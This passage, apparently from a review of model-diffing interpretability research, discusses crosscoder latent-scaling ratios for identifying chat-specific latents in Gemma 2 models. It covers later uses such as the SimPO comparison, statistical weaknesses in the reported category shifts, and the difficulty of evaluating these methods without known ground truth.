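In a third attempt, Dumas and colleagues took a dictionary trained on the base model, computed its strengths from chat activations and selected latents with low ratios. The results were not interpretable, so a low ratio did not guarantee a meaningful latent. The researchers suggest several possible causes, including interference from template tokens, too large a difference between the models, and a base dictionary with too little capacity or training. The calculation may also contribute, because when the strengths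 come from chat activations alone, a latent can fire on an accidental feature of those activations that the base activations lack, which lowers the ratio.

### Later use and scope

In *Beyond the Leaderboard*, Boughorbel, Dalvi and colleagues (2025) used latent scaling to study what changed when further training on human preferences turned Google's Gemma 2 9B chat model into a version called SimPO. A BatchTopK crosscoder trained on these two models had no latents with norms in either exclusive range, so they compared each model with the base model and used the error and reconstruction ratios to identify model-specific latents. They found 113 for the original chat model and 92 for SimPO.

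The latents were then sorted into categories, and some of the reported changes in the categories' shares rest on very few latents. The 43.8% rise in the share for linguistic capabilities matches a change from 7 of 112 latents to 8 of 89. If one of those 8 latents had failed the test, the rise would have been 27%. The two lists also come from separately trained crosscoders, so random variation in training could account for a difference of this size.

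Other projects adopted BatchTopK without latent scaling. Kassem and colleagues rank latents by decoder norm, as do Jiralerspong and Bricken for their standard crosscoder. For narrow fine-tuning, they use steering to test whether a latent controls the trained behavior, but steering doesn't show whether the original model already represented the concept.

Minder and colleagues tested only middle layers of models with about 1 to 8 billion parameters, and they make no firm claims about what latents mean or do in larger models or at other layers. Even if a latent has a low ratio at layer 13 of Gemma 2 2B's 26 layers, the base model may represent the concept at a different layer. The researchers focused on chat-only latents and did little work on base-only and shared ones, where fine-tuning may have removed or altered concepts.

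There is no known list of the concepts that fine-tuning introduced into these models. Dumas and colleagues say this makes it hard to compare methods objectively, and they began building an evaluation framework around models with known modifications. Kassem and colleagues compared a model with an identical copy to check for false discoveries, but this would reveal little about latent scaling, because identical activations always give a ratio of 1. The synthetic data of Jiralerspong and Bricken would be more informative if both artificial models used the same coordinates. Researchers could then count how many shared concepts pass the test and how many exclusive ones fail it.
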